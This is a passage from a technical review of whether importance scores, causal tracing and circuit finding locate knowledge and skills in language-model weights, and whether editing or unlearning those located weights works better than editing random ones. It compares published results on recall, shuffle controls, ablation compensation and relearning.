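4. Calculate recall, the share of the altered neurons that the method selected.

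They compared five methods, including integrated gradients, which Eswar and colleagues also used. Activations scores neurons by how active they are, and Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures the effect. Slimming and Hard Concrete learn a mask over all neurons together, much as grafting learns a mask over weights. Hard Concrete freezes the model's weights and searches for a small set of neurons that still lets the model reproduce the sentence.

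All five methods did far better than chance, and the two that learn a mask did best. When Chang and colleagues altered 0.1% of the neurons and let each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the altered neurons in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5% of them.

A method can have high recall even when most of the neurons it selects are wrong. In this test, the methods select five neurons for every altered one, so at 80% recall only about 16% of the selected neurons are correct, and even a perfect method couldn't exceed 20%. Similarly, a region chosen with a loose threshold may contain the right weights but consist mostly of others.

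Recall was also lower when the sentence was spread over 1% of the neurons. Chang and colleagues suggest that information is easier to find when it is concentrated in fewer weights. If so, recall would probably fall below their best figures for a broad skill such as arithmetic, which no one has confined to a few neurons. Boglioni and colleagues planted invented personal details more naturally, in individually chosen weights and alongside ordinary training text, but they used the result to judge unlearning methods, not importance rankings.

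### Deleting text that a model memorised by itself

Chang and colleagues' second test uses passages that the models had memorised in pre-training, including addresses, poems and Bible verses. The neurons that truly store these passages are unknown, so the researchers located neurons for one passage at a time, disabled them and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also tested the model's memory of the other passages and its perplexity on random text. The results below are for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

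| Method | Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 0.5% | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | 0.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
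| Random | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Hard Concrete and integrated gradients are better compared at settings that erase a similar amount of the target, because removing more of the target usually harms more of everything else. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of the neurons removes almost as much of the target as integrated gradients with 0.5%, and does slightly less harm elsewhere. Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Hard Concrete erases the most and integrated gradients spares other memories best, which is true when both methods disable the same number of neurons. That isn't a fair comparison of precision, because the two methods then remove different amounts of the target.

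Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, but it did worse than Hard Concrete in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Disabling the top 0.5% of neurons as ranked by Zero-Out lowered accuracy on the target by 46.1 points, compared with 57.1 for Hard Concrete. The effects of removing single neurons didn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together, the same problem that affects importance scores when weights interact.

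Disabling the neurons identified for one address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and harm also spread among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use some of the same neurons for related texts. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations because the true location is unknown.

The two tests ranked the methods in much the same order, which makes both tests more credible. But both concern text that a model can recite word for word, so they don't show how well the methods would locate a skill that has to work on new problems.

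### Shuffling the selected weights

When a method selects many weights from one layer and few from another, removing them might destroy a skill because the method found the right weights, or only because it selected many weights from the right layer. Shuffling distinguishes between these explanations by keeping the number of selected weights in each layer the same but choosing their positions within the layer at random.

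Several pruning scores failed this test. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied pruning methods, including Lee and colleagues' first-order saliency method, SNIP, in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. These methods choose which weights to keep in a network that is untrained or has been reset to its random starting values, then train those weights. Shuffling the chosen positions within each layer didn't lower the final accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Neither did calculating the scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels.

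Su and colleagues then used a simple rule to set how many weights each layer should keep, and chose those weights at random instead of by score. With 90% of its weights removed, a VGG19 classifier reached 93.77% accuracy, compared with 93.65% using SNIP and 93.70% for the full network.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, also found that shuffling made little difference with SNIP, magnitude and two other scores. When they reversed the rankings and removed the supposedly most important weights, accuracy fell for SNIP and magnitude, so those rankings did contain some information. The useful information seems to have been how many weights each layer needed, rather than which ones.

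This result doesn't apply directly to localisation, because it concerns pruning before training, when the weights in a layer are random numbers and there is no skill to find. When Frankle and colleagues pruned later in training, the same scores gave better networks, and shuffling did increasing harm. Su and colleagues likewise found a method for partly trained networks that passed their checks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a more recent method that did better than its shuffled versions on a small image classifier, especially when few weights remained.

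Shuffling tests of this kind seem to be rare for regions in language models. The random row in the table above comes close to one, because Chang and colleagues randomly chose the same number of neurons in each layer as the other methods did. These random neurons had almost no effect, so the choice of neurons matters for memorised passages.

For single weights, the shuffle should stay within each matrix. A stricter version for Wanda would keep the number of selected weights for each input and shuffle which outputs they connect to. If the shuffled selection caused the same damage, the method would have located important inputs rather than important weights.

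### What ablation can miss

Most of these checks depend on ablation, which can overstate or understate the importance of the part being tested. Zeroing that part may give later layers a combination of values they never received in training, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill, so the part seems more important than it is. Backup components may also compensate for some of the loss, which hides some of the part's importance.

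McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a baseball player played, and calculated two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to that logit.
- The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let the change pass through the rest of the model.

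The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because replacing one layer's output can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, replacing one attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions offset about 70% of the drop in the logit, so a layer that had added 10 to the logit would appear to have added only about 3.

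A simplified version of their toy model shows how ablation can completely miss an important component. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component and f is its backup. Normally x equals u and f is 0, so y = u. If a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes u, so y is still u. Ablation therefore gives x an importance of zero, although x produced the entire output in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues conclude that a small ablation effect doesn't prove a component is unimportant, and that more important components may be more robust to removal. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain this robustness because they trained the model without it. Their experiments removed whole layers, and single weights may behave differently. Still, ranking weights by ablation damage could underrate the parts of a skill that are most robust to removal.

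The choice of replacement value also matters. Instead of zeros, McGrath and colleagues inserted the layer's outputs from other prompts, which kept the inserted values within the range the layer normally produces. They did this with 15 prompts and averaged the results, which varied a lot between replacements. A weight can't be replaced this way because its value is the same on every prompt. But a researcher could replace the weight's contribution, w × x, with w times the average of its input x. That would remove the information the weight passes on while keeping its average contribution to the layer.

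### Models with few enough weights to read

Another approach is to build models whose weights are easier to understand. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces nearly all of its weights to be exactly zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether each remaining weight has a purpose that can be described briefly.

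They examined a model trained on Python code, in which about 99% of the weights are zero, and a model trained on simple stories, in which about 98% are. For comparison, they used an ordinary (dense) version of the story model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks and tested each one as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every position in a body of text.
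2. Show the most affected positions to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short programs. One such program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".
3. Score each candidate by keeping the weight active only where the description applies, then only where it doesn't.
4. Keep the best candidate and test it on new text.

The first part of the score is *recovery*. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere and L_f the loss with it on only where the description applies, then

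recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

The second part, the *inverse*, uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where the description does *not* apply. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 for the intact model, 2.3404 without the weight, 2.3401 with the weight on only where the description applies, and 2.3403 with it on only where it doesn't. Recovery is then 0.75 and the inverse is 0.25, so the score is 0.75, just enough to pass.

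A description must also apply to no more than half of all positions. A description that applied to a random share p of positions would score about p, so chance should give at most 0.5. The strictest test used ten more text samples and required a weight's average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
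| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. By the strictest column, which is the safest to use, most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss had one.

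Some failures may come from the limits of the descriptions. One weight in the code model helps determine when the model closes a quotation. Its best description scored −0.98 when the program could examine only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also examine the previous eight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their programs can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so they consider their figures a lower bound. Even a good description only predicts when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it computes.

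The dense results give reason to doubt that a single weight in an ordinary model has one purpose, but they don't show that skills have no location there. A weight could matter for both arithmetic and dates and fail the test because no short description covers both. Dense models also had few weights with a large individual effect, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none, so noise makes their scores unreliable. Testing single weights can't rule out a set of weights that is essential to a skill. All four models are small, and the study covers weights in MLP blocks and doesn't test any importance ranking. A useful next step would be to run rankings such as Wanda or Fisher on a sparse model and compare the results with mechanisms that researchers have worked out by hand.

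### The minimum set of controls

A claim that certain weights store a skill needs at least these checks:

1. Plant a comparable ability in known weights of a similar model and report how many of them the method finds and how many others it selects. For arithmetic, this could mean teaching an invented operation while training only the chosen weights.
2. Calculate the scores again on scrambled data. If the resulting region works just as well, the identification dataset has contributed nothing.
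3. Shuffle the region within each matrix several times and compare the damage with that from the original region.
4. Use another skill's region of the same size, found by the same method, as a further control.
5. Use more than one replacement value when ablating, and test sufficiency as well as necessity, for example by grafting.
6. Test the skill on new examples in other formats. Measure closely related abilities and fluency on ordinary text, and compare methods at equal damage to the skill.
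7. Repeat the scoring on fresh samples and on a different dataset, and report how far the regions overlap.

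## Does knowing where knowledge is stored tell you where to edit?

Many editing and unlearning methods first locate the weights that store a fact and then change only those weights. If those are the right weights, this seems like the obvious way to correct or delete the fact.

This plan assumes that an edit works best where the knowledge is stored. To test that, researchers have to make the same edit in several places and compare the results, because an edit that succeeds in one place might have worked just as well in another.

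### Causal tracing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran this test on single facts in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They located the facts with causal tracing, which looks for the internal vectors that carry a fact while the model answers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the output of every MLP block at every token. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
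2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token replace the outputs of a few neighbouring layers with the saved ones.
4. Record how much of the lost probability comes back, and repeat for every token and layer.

The result is the tracing effect:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

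If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues used the highest value across all tokens as a layer's effect. Causal tracing measures activations, so concluding that a layer's *weights* store the fact requires a further inference.

### Tracing effects barely predict where an edit works

ROME, a method for editing facts, changes W_out in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer. It edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early layers. For many individual facts, however, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

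Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored it by the probability p of the new answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Where tracing located a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing found there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

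This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. But the same pattern appeared on a harder measure, how well the new answer carried over to reworded prompts. On that measure, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

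A fact spread over many layers might be easy to edit anywhere, because every layer holds some of it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points. They got similar results with a second dataset, with the smaller GPT2-XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

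They also tried four other editing problems, in case replacing a fact was the wrong test. Three of these were erasing the correct answer, making the model more confident in it, and training the model to give whatever answer it had produced from the noisy prompt. In these three, tracing never added more than 1.5 points.

The exception was the fourth problem, *fact forcing*, which trains the model to give the correct answer even when the subject is noisy. Tracing added 2.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and 3.2 points with five. Some agreement is unsurprising, because fact forcing and causal tracing use the same noisy input and have the same goal. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this problem, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results.

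Causal tracing can also point to a different layer to edit when the prompt for the same fact is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording, though these are only a few examples.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working well in later layers where tracing effects had declined. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, since the two measures can agree well across layers on average even if tracing doesn't show which layer suits a particular fact.

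Choosing individual neurons to edit might work better than choosing a whole layer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects neurons for each fact and reports more successful edits than methods based on causal tracing, with some loss of fluency. But the methods differ in more than how they locate facts, so the comparison doesn't show that better localisation caused the improvement.

### Random regions do as well as located ones

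In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning in located regions with unlearning in random ones. They made two instruction-tuned models forget 10% of the 4,000 question-answer pairs in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They selected individual *value vectors*, each of which is a neuron's row of W_out.

They tested three ways of choosing the vectors:

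- *Activations* multiplies each neuron's average activation by the length of its value vector.
- *MemFlex* computes gradients on the forget and retain sets after replacing the correct answers with random ones. It selects a vector if its forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from its retain gradient.
- *WAGLE* starts from the product of a weight and its gradient on the forget set, then subtracts a term based on both gradients to penalise interference with the retain set.

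The second condition in MemFlex was very loose in this experiment. Lee and colleagues excluded a vector only if the cosine between its two gradients was at least 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees or less. The selection may therefore have depended mainly on the size of the forget gradient.

For each method, they trained only the top 10% of value vectors, using NPO, an objective that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to a frozen copy of the model. They measured memory by *extraction strength*. If a model must be given the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength for that answer is 0.7.

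Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, producing a series of models that had forgotten progressively more. They did this because comparing methods after a fixed amount of training would be unfair, as one might have forgotten more and another kept more. The trade-off score is the area under the curve of what the blended models kept against what they forgot. The second score is TOFU's forgetting score when general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both scores, and the forgetting score's maximum is zero.

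| Value vectors trained | LLaMA3.1-8B: trade-off | LLaMA3.1-8B: forgetting | OLMo2-7B: trade-off | OLMo2-7B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors came first in every column. On LLaMA3.1-8B's trade-off score, they are effectively tied with WAGLE, because their lead is smaller than the standard deviation between random selections (0.005). On OLMo2-7B, they lead clearly on the same score.

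The learning rates suggest that the located vectors did have some special influence. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each method until the model had forgotten nearly everything, and random vectors needed a rate six times higher than vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE did. These two methods may have found vectors that affect the forget set strongly but the retain set just as much.

Lee and colleagues also tested WAGLE on LLaMA3.1-8B by selecting individual weights, as it was designed to do. Its trade-off score was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights. This is a weak test, because WAGLE's original procedure trains the top 80% of weights, and a random 80% would share about four-fifths of its weights with any other selection of that size. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with whole adapter modules, which the original MemFlex selects.

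### Planting the knowledge in a known place

The three methods may have failed only because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues made sure they knew the right ones:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights of a model on the retain set only. The result is the ideal that unlearning should reach.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, which confined the new knowledge to a known region.
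3. They picked another 10% at random from the remaining vectors.
4. They ran the same unlearning method twice, once changing only the vectors that held the knowledge and once changing only the others.

They did this with four unlearning methods on both models, using five random seeds. The methods were NPO, one that directly raises the loss on the forget set, one that trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know", and one that pushes the model's internal vectors in a random direction.

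Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. Across both scores, the p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.72. A high p-value doesn't prove that two conditions are equal, especially with five seeds, but the average trade-off scores never differed by more than 0.007. Each region had the higher average in four of the eight comparisons. On a second dataset, made of invented personal records, the scores were 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

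These unlearning methods target only the model's final answers or, in one case, its internal vectors at a single layer, so they may give little guidance about which weights to restore. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model to reproduce the ideal model's MLP outputs at *every* layer. The weight vectors that had never held the knowledge could match those outputs about as well as the ones that had.

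The experiment covers only MLP value vectors, although attention weights may store knowledge too. Lee and colleagues also planted the knowledge artificially, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights together. They chose 10% partly because it let the model learn the forget set about as well as full training did, but they can't be sure the result carries over to knowledge a model learned naturally.

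### How two different edits give the same answer

A model's answer depends on a sum of many contributions, so an edit can cancel a contribution without touching the weights that produce it. Suppose two neurons in one MLP layer affect how strongly the layer's output supports a certain answer:

support = m₁a + m₂b

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neurons' activations, and a and b measure how far their value vectors point towards the answer. Training stored the fact by setting a to 1.5, while b is 0. The table compares two ways of removing the fact.

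| Edit | Original question (m₁ = 2, m₂ = 1) | Reworded question (m₁ = 2, m₂ = 0.2) | Unrelated question (m₁ = 0, m₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set b to −3 | 0 | 2.4 | −3 |

Both edits work perfectly on the original question. But changing b leaves the fact stored in a, so most of the support returns when the question is reworded. Changing b also disturbs an unrelated question. Further training that moved b back to zero would restore the fact completely.

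A real layer has thousands of neurons, so an edit can spread over many value vectors whose combined effect closely follows m₁. Such an edit may also give the right result on reworded and unrelated questions. This could explain why the planted location didn't matter. Lee and colleagues drew both regions at random from the whole model, so nearly every layer would have contained vectors from each.

The same thing can happen between layers. Because all blocks add to the same vector, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote, and an earlier layer can change the input that a later one reads. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME can override information from five or ten layers by editing a single layer outside that range. They think many layers *could* store a given fact and some happen to store it. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

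### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that this is because it finds the wrong stage of the process. When a model names an athlete's sport, early MLP layers first add information about the athlete to the token's vector, which Guo and colleagues call *fact lookup*. Later attention heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. A method that measures effects on the output may favour the extraction stage, and editing that stage leaves the stored fact intact for other routes to use.

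They located the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in two ways. For athletes, they trained probes to read the correct sport from each layer's activations and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then identified the MLP blocks that most affect the answer *through* those components.

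Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components. In one experiment, they made the models forget that certain athletes play basketball. They tested the models with the original prompt and with a multiple-choice question listing four sports.

| Components trained | Correct answers, original prompt | Correct answers, multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
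| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

The clearest example of an edit that stops a model from recalling a fact in only one format used attribution patching to choose what to change. After the edit, the model never gave the right sport for the original prompt but usually picked it from a list. Editing the fact-lookup layers instead made the forgetting carry over to the list format.

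The advantage over training the whole model is harder to interpret. Guessing would give about 25%, so both 11.0% and 19.6% are below chance. The lower figure may mean that the model avoids "basketball" more strongly rather than that it has forgotten more. The random components aren't a good control in this experiment because training them barely removed the fact even from the original prompt.

Replacing facts gave better evidence. When Guo and colleagues taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, only edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40%. They also beat edits to randomly chosen MLP blocks there, so the benefit didn't come merely from editing MLPs. When the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

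To test whether the edits had removed the old facts, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. However, training random components or the whole model gave results that Guo and colleagues describe as competitive, so the test is stronger evidence that causal tracing led to a bad place to edit than that the fact-lookup layers are the best place.

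They also used probes to read the athletes' sports from the edited models' activations. After edits guided by causal tracing, the early layers still represented the correct sport almost perfectly, while edits to the fact-lookup layers removed much more of this information. This test is less independent than the relearning test because similar probes had helped choose the fact-lookup layers.

### Locations that move during training

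No direct replication of Guo and colleagues' result seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the closest comparison, *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from a different kind of localisation. They searched Mistral-7B for each task's circuit, treating single weight matrices as components. They then fine-tuned only the 800 most important components and compared the results with those from fine-tuning 800 random ones with the same balance of attention and MLP components.

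On arithmetic, training only the circuit or only the random components worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to circuits moving during training. Localisation before fine-tuning identifies the components the model uses at that point, but fine-tuning may come to rely on others, which the researcher has frozen. When they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, then started again and trained only those components, arithmetic improved substantially. This supports their explanation, but it isn't a practical method because it requires completing the training that localisation was supposed to guide.

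Attention components moved more than MLP components in these experiments, so localisation should work better for facts, which depend more on MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues tested this by making the model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge and the habit of continuing a repeated pattern. In the table, "forgotten" is the error rate on what the model was meant to unlearn, and "kept" is its accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

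| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Biology: kept | Pattern: forgotten | Pattern: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit's lead over random components was larger for biology, as predicted, but only 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on what the model kept. Two tasks are too few to establish a general difference between facts and skills. But Guo and colleagues tested only facts, and these results suggest caution about applying their findings to a skill such as arithmetic.

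### Layers, weights and lasting removal

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they located different things. Hase and colleagues tested methods that locate knowledge by measuring effects on the model's output, and Guo and colleagues also found that such methods identify poor places to edit. The positive result came from locating an intermediate step, which required manual analysis of how the model recalls facts.

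The two studies also edited different units. Guo and colleagues chose whole MLP blocks at particular depths, while Lee and colleagues compared two sets of vectors scattered through the same layers. The choice of layers may matter even if the choice of vectors within them does not, as with the pruning scores that failed the shuffling test. To test this, researchers could plant knowledge in certain vectors of early layers only, then compare unlearning in other vectors of those layers with unlearning in late layers.

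Location may also matter little because wanted and unwanted knowledge share the same parts of the network. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less overlap between their internal representations consistently forgot more of the unwanted knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge.

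The studies also define success differently. Hase and colleagues measured whether the answer changed, while Lee and colleagues measured how much of the answer the model could still complete. Neither group tried to restore the old knowledge with further training. As the two-neuron example shows, an edit that only suppresses a fact could score the same on these measures as one that erases it.

Some evidence suggests that the true location matters more for lasting removal. When Boglioni and colleagues confined unlearning to the weights where they had planted e-mail addresses, later training brought back fewer addresses than with the other unlearning methods they tried. But those methods also used different training objectives, so location may not be the only cause. Repeating Lee and colleagues' comparison and adding a relearning test at the end would separate the effect of location from that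 of the training objective.

Developers can also decide where knowledge goes while they train the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training so that developers could remove it later. Recovering the knowledge after removal took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. Recovery took only 50 steps after ordinary unlearning with RMU, the method that pushes internal vectors in a random direction. This approach of confining knowledge during training avoids having to find it afterwards, but it can't help with a model that has already been trained.

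## What makes an edit to the selected weights safe?

An edit is any deliberate change to the selected weights, such as zeroing, rescaling or retraining them. It is safe if it passes four tests:

1. The target skill or knowledge is gone, or has changed as intended.
2. The model keeps its other abilities.
3. The result survives reworded questions and further training.
4. Repeated edits don't accumulate damage.

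### How a good ranking can fail each test

An edit can change important weights and still leave the target in place, because the rest of the network compensates. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, tried to make ResNet-18 forget a tenth of its training images, all from two classes of CIFAR-10. One method they tested, CritMem, resets the most important channel for an image, then the next, until the network mislabels that image. (A channel is the group of weights that produces one output of a convolutional layer.) They reset the channels selected for all the images, then trained those channels on the remaining training images. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 13.3 percentage points higher than in a network trained without them. Resetting the channels had been enough to make the network mislabel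 each image, but the later training apparently restored many of the correct predictions.

An edit can also fail the second test because the top-ranked weights matter for other inputs too. In the same setting, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues ranked individual weights by first-order saliency on the forget set and reset the top 15%. The resulting network was 15.1 points less accurate than the retrained network on the forgotten images and 11.6 points less accurate on ordinary test images.

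The third test is difficult because a score depends on the prompts in the identification dataset and on the current weights. It can miss another mechanism that produces the same answer, or a skill that a little training would bring back. For example, Guo and colleagues used causal tracing to guide edits to a model, then recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information by retraining it on facts about other athletes.

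Edits that work separately can interfere when combined in one model. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the image model ViT-B/32 for each of eight recognition tasks, using a method called LoTA to change only top-ranked weights. When they added all eight sets of changes to the original model, the combined model reached on average only 74% of the accuracy that the separate copies had reached on their own tasks.

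Damage also builds up over successive edits. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, scores on the earlier tasks fell by more than 10 points on average by the end. Each task involved a whole round of training, so a long series of single-fact edits with a method such as ROME may behave differently.

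### From one small change to many large ones

An importance score estimates the effect of changing one weight. If an edit changes k weights, the second-order formula for the loss contains k curvature terms and k(k − 1)/2 interactions between pairs. Most scores leave out the interactions. In a model with 8 billion weights, an edit to 0.1% of them involves about 32 trillion pairs.

Interactions can be tiny and still dominate the result. Suppose an edit moves k weights by the same amount δ. Each weight has curvature h, and the interaction between each pair is a small fraction c of h. Adding up the separate estimates predicts a rise in the loss of ½khδ². The full formula gives

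½khδ² × (1 + (k − 1)c)

With 1,000 weights and c = 0.01, the rise is about 11 times as large as predicted. The pair of redundant weights that shared an input has k = 2 and c = 1, so deleting both did twice the predicted damage. In a real network, interactions can be positive or negative and may partly cancel. But fine-tuning moves weights together to change the output, so there is no reason to expect the interactions to cancel completely.

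Large changes also make the formula less accurate. After the first edit, a ranking computed on the original model may be out of date.

Iurada and colleagues derive a limit on how much an edit for one task can disturb another. To first order, if the edit moves k weights by at most μ each, and the output's gradient for each of those weights is at most η on the other task's data, then

change in the output ≤ k × μ × η

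They print k² instead of k, which is also valid but looser. Choosing weights with a ranking can reduce η, but k and μ depend on how the edit is made.

Retraining the selected weights has an advantage over zeroing them because training recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can respond to interactions between weights as they appear. However, it responds only to damage that shows up in the training data.

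### Selecting the weights that memorise particular examples

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues based their own method on a definition of memorisation:

memorisation = P(correct label if the example was in the training data) − P(correct label if it wasn't)

If a network would label an unusual photograph correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time without training on it, the score is 0.6. Unlearning should remove only this difference, because the network would be right 30% of the time even if it had never seen the photograph.

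Earlier studies disagreed about whether memorisation happens in the last layers or in channels scattered through the network. Resetting only the last few layers didn't make the network forget enough. Resetting the first layers worked better, but often lowered accuracy on test images. The method that Torkzadehmahani and colleagues settled on, called DEL, selects channels from anywhere in the network:

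1. Calculate each weight's first-order saliency on the forget set.
2. Score each channel by averaging its highest weight scores.
3. Select the top channels until they contain a chosen share of the network's weights, such as 30%.
4. Reset those weights, then train them and the final classification layer on the retain set.

They argue that it is easier to choose whole channels than single weights, since averaging smooths out errors in the scores. With 15% of the weights selected, switching to whole channels cut the gap in accuracy on the forgotten images between the edited and retrained networks from 15.1 points to 1.6. The drop in accuracy on test images shrank from 11.6 points to 4.4.

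The next table shows differences in accuracy from a retrained network, in percentage points. A difference of zero is ideal for the forgotten images. In CIFAR-10, the forget set is again a tenth of the training images, taken from two classes. In ImageNet-100, it is a random sample of the training images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: forgotten images | CIFAR-10: test images | ImageNet-100: forgotten images | ImageNet-100: test images |
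|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEL, 30% of weights | −0.4 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| Largest gradients, 30% of weights | +2.8 | −4.6 | −1.4 | −6.1 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | +11.2 | −2.7 | +14.1 | −5.4 |
| All weights, retain set only, with an L1 penalty | +1.5 | −2.1 | +5.6 | −1.1 |

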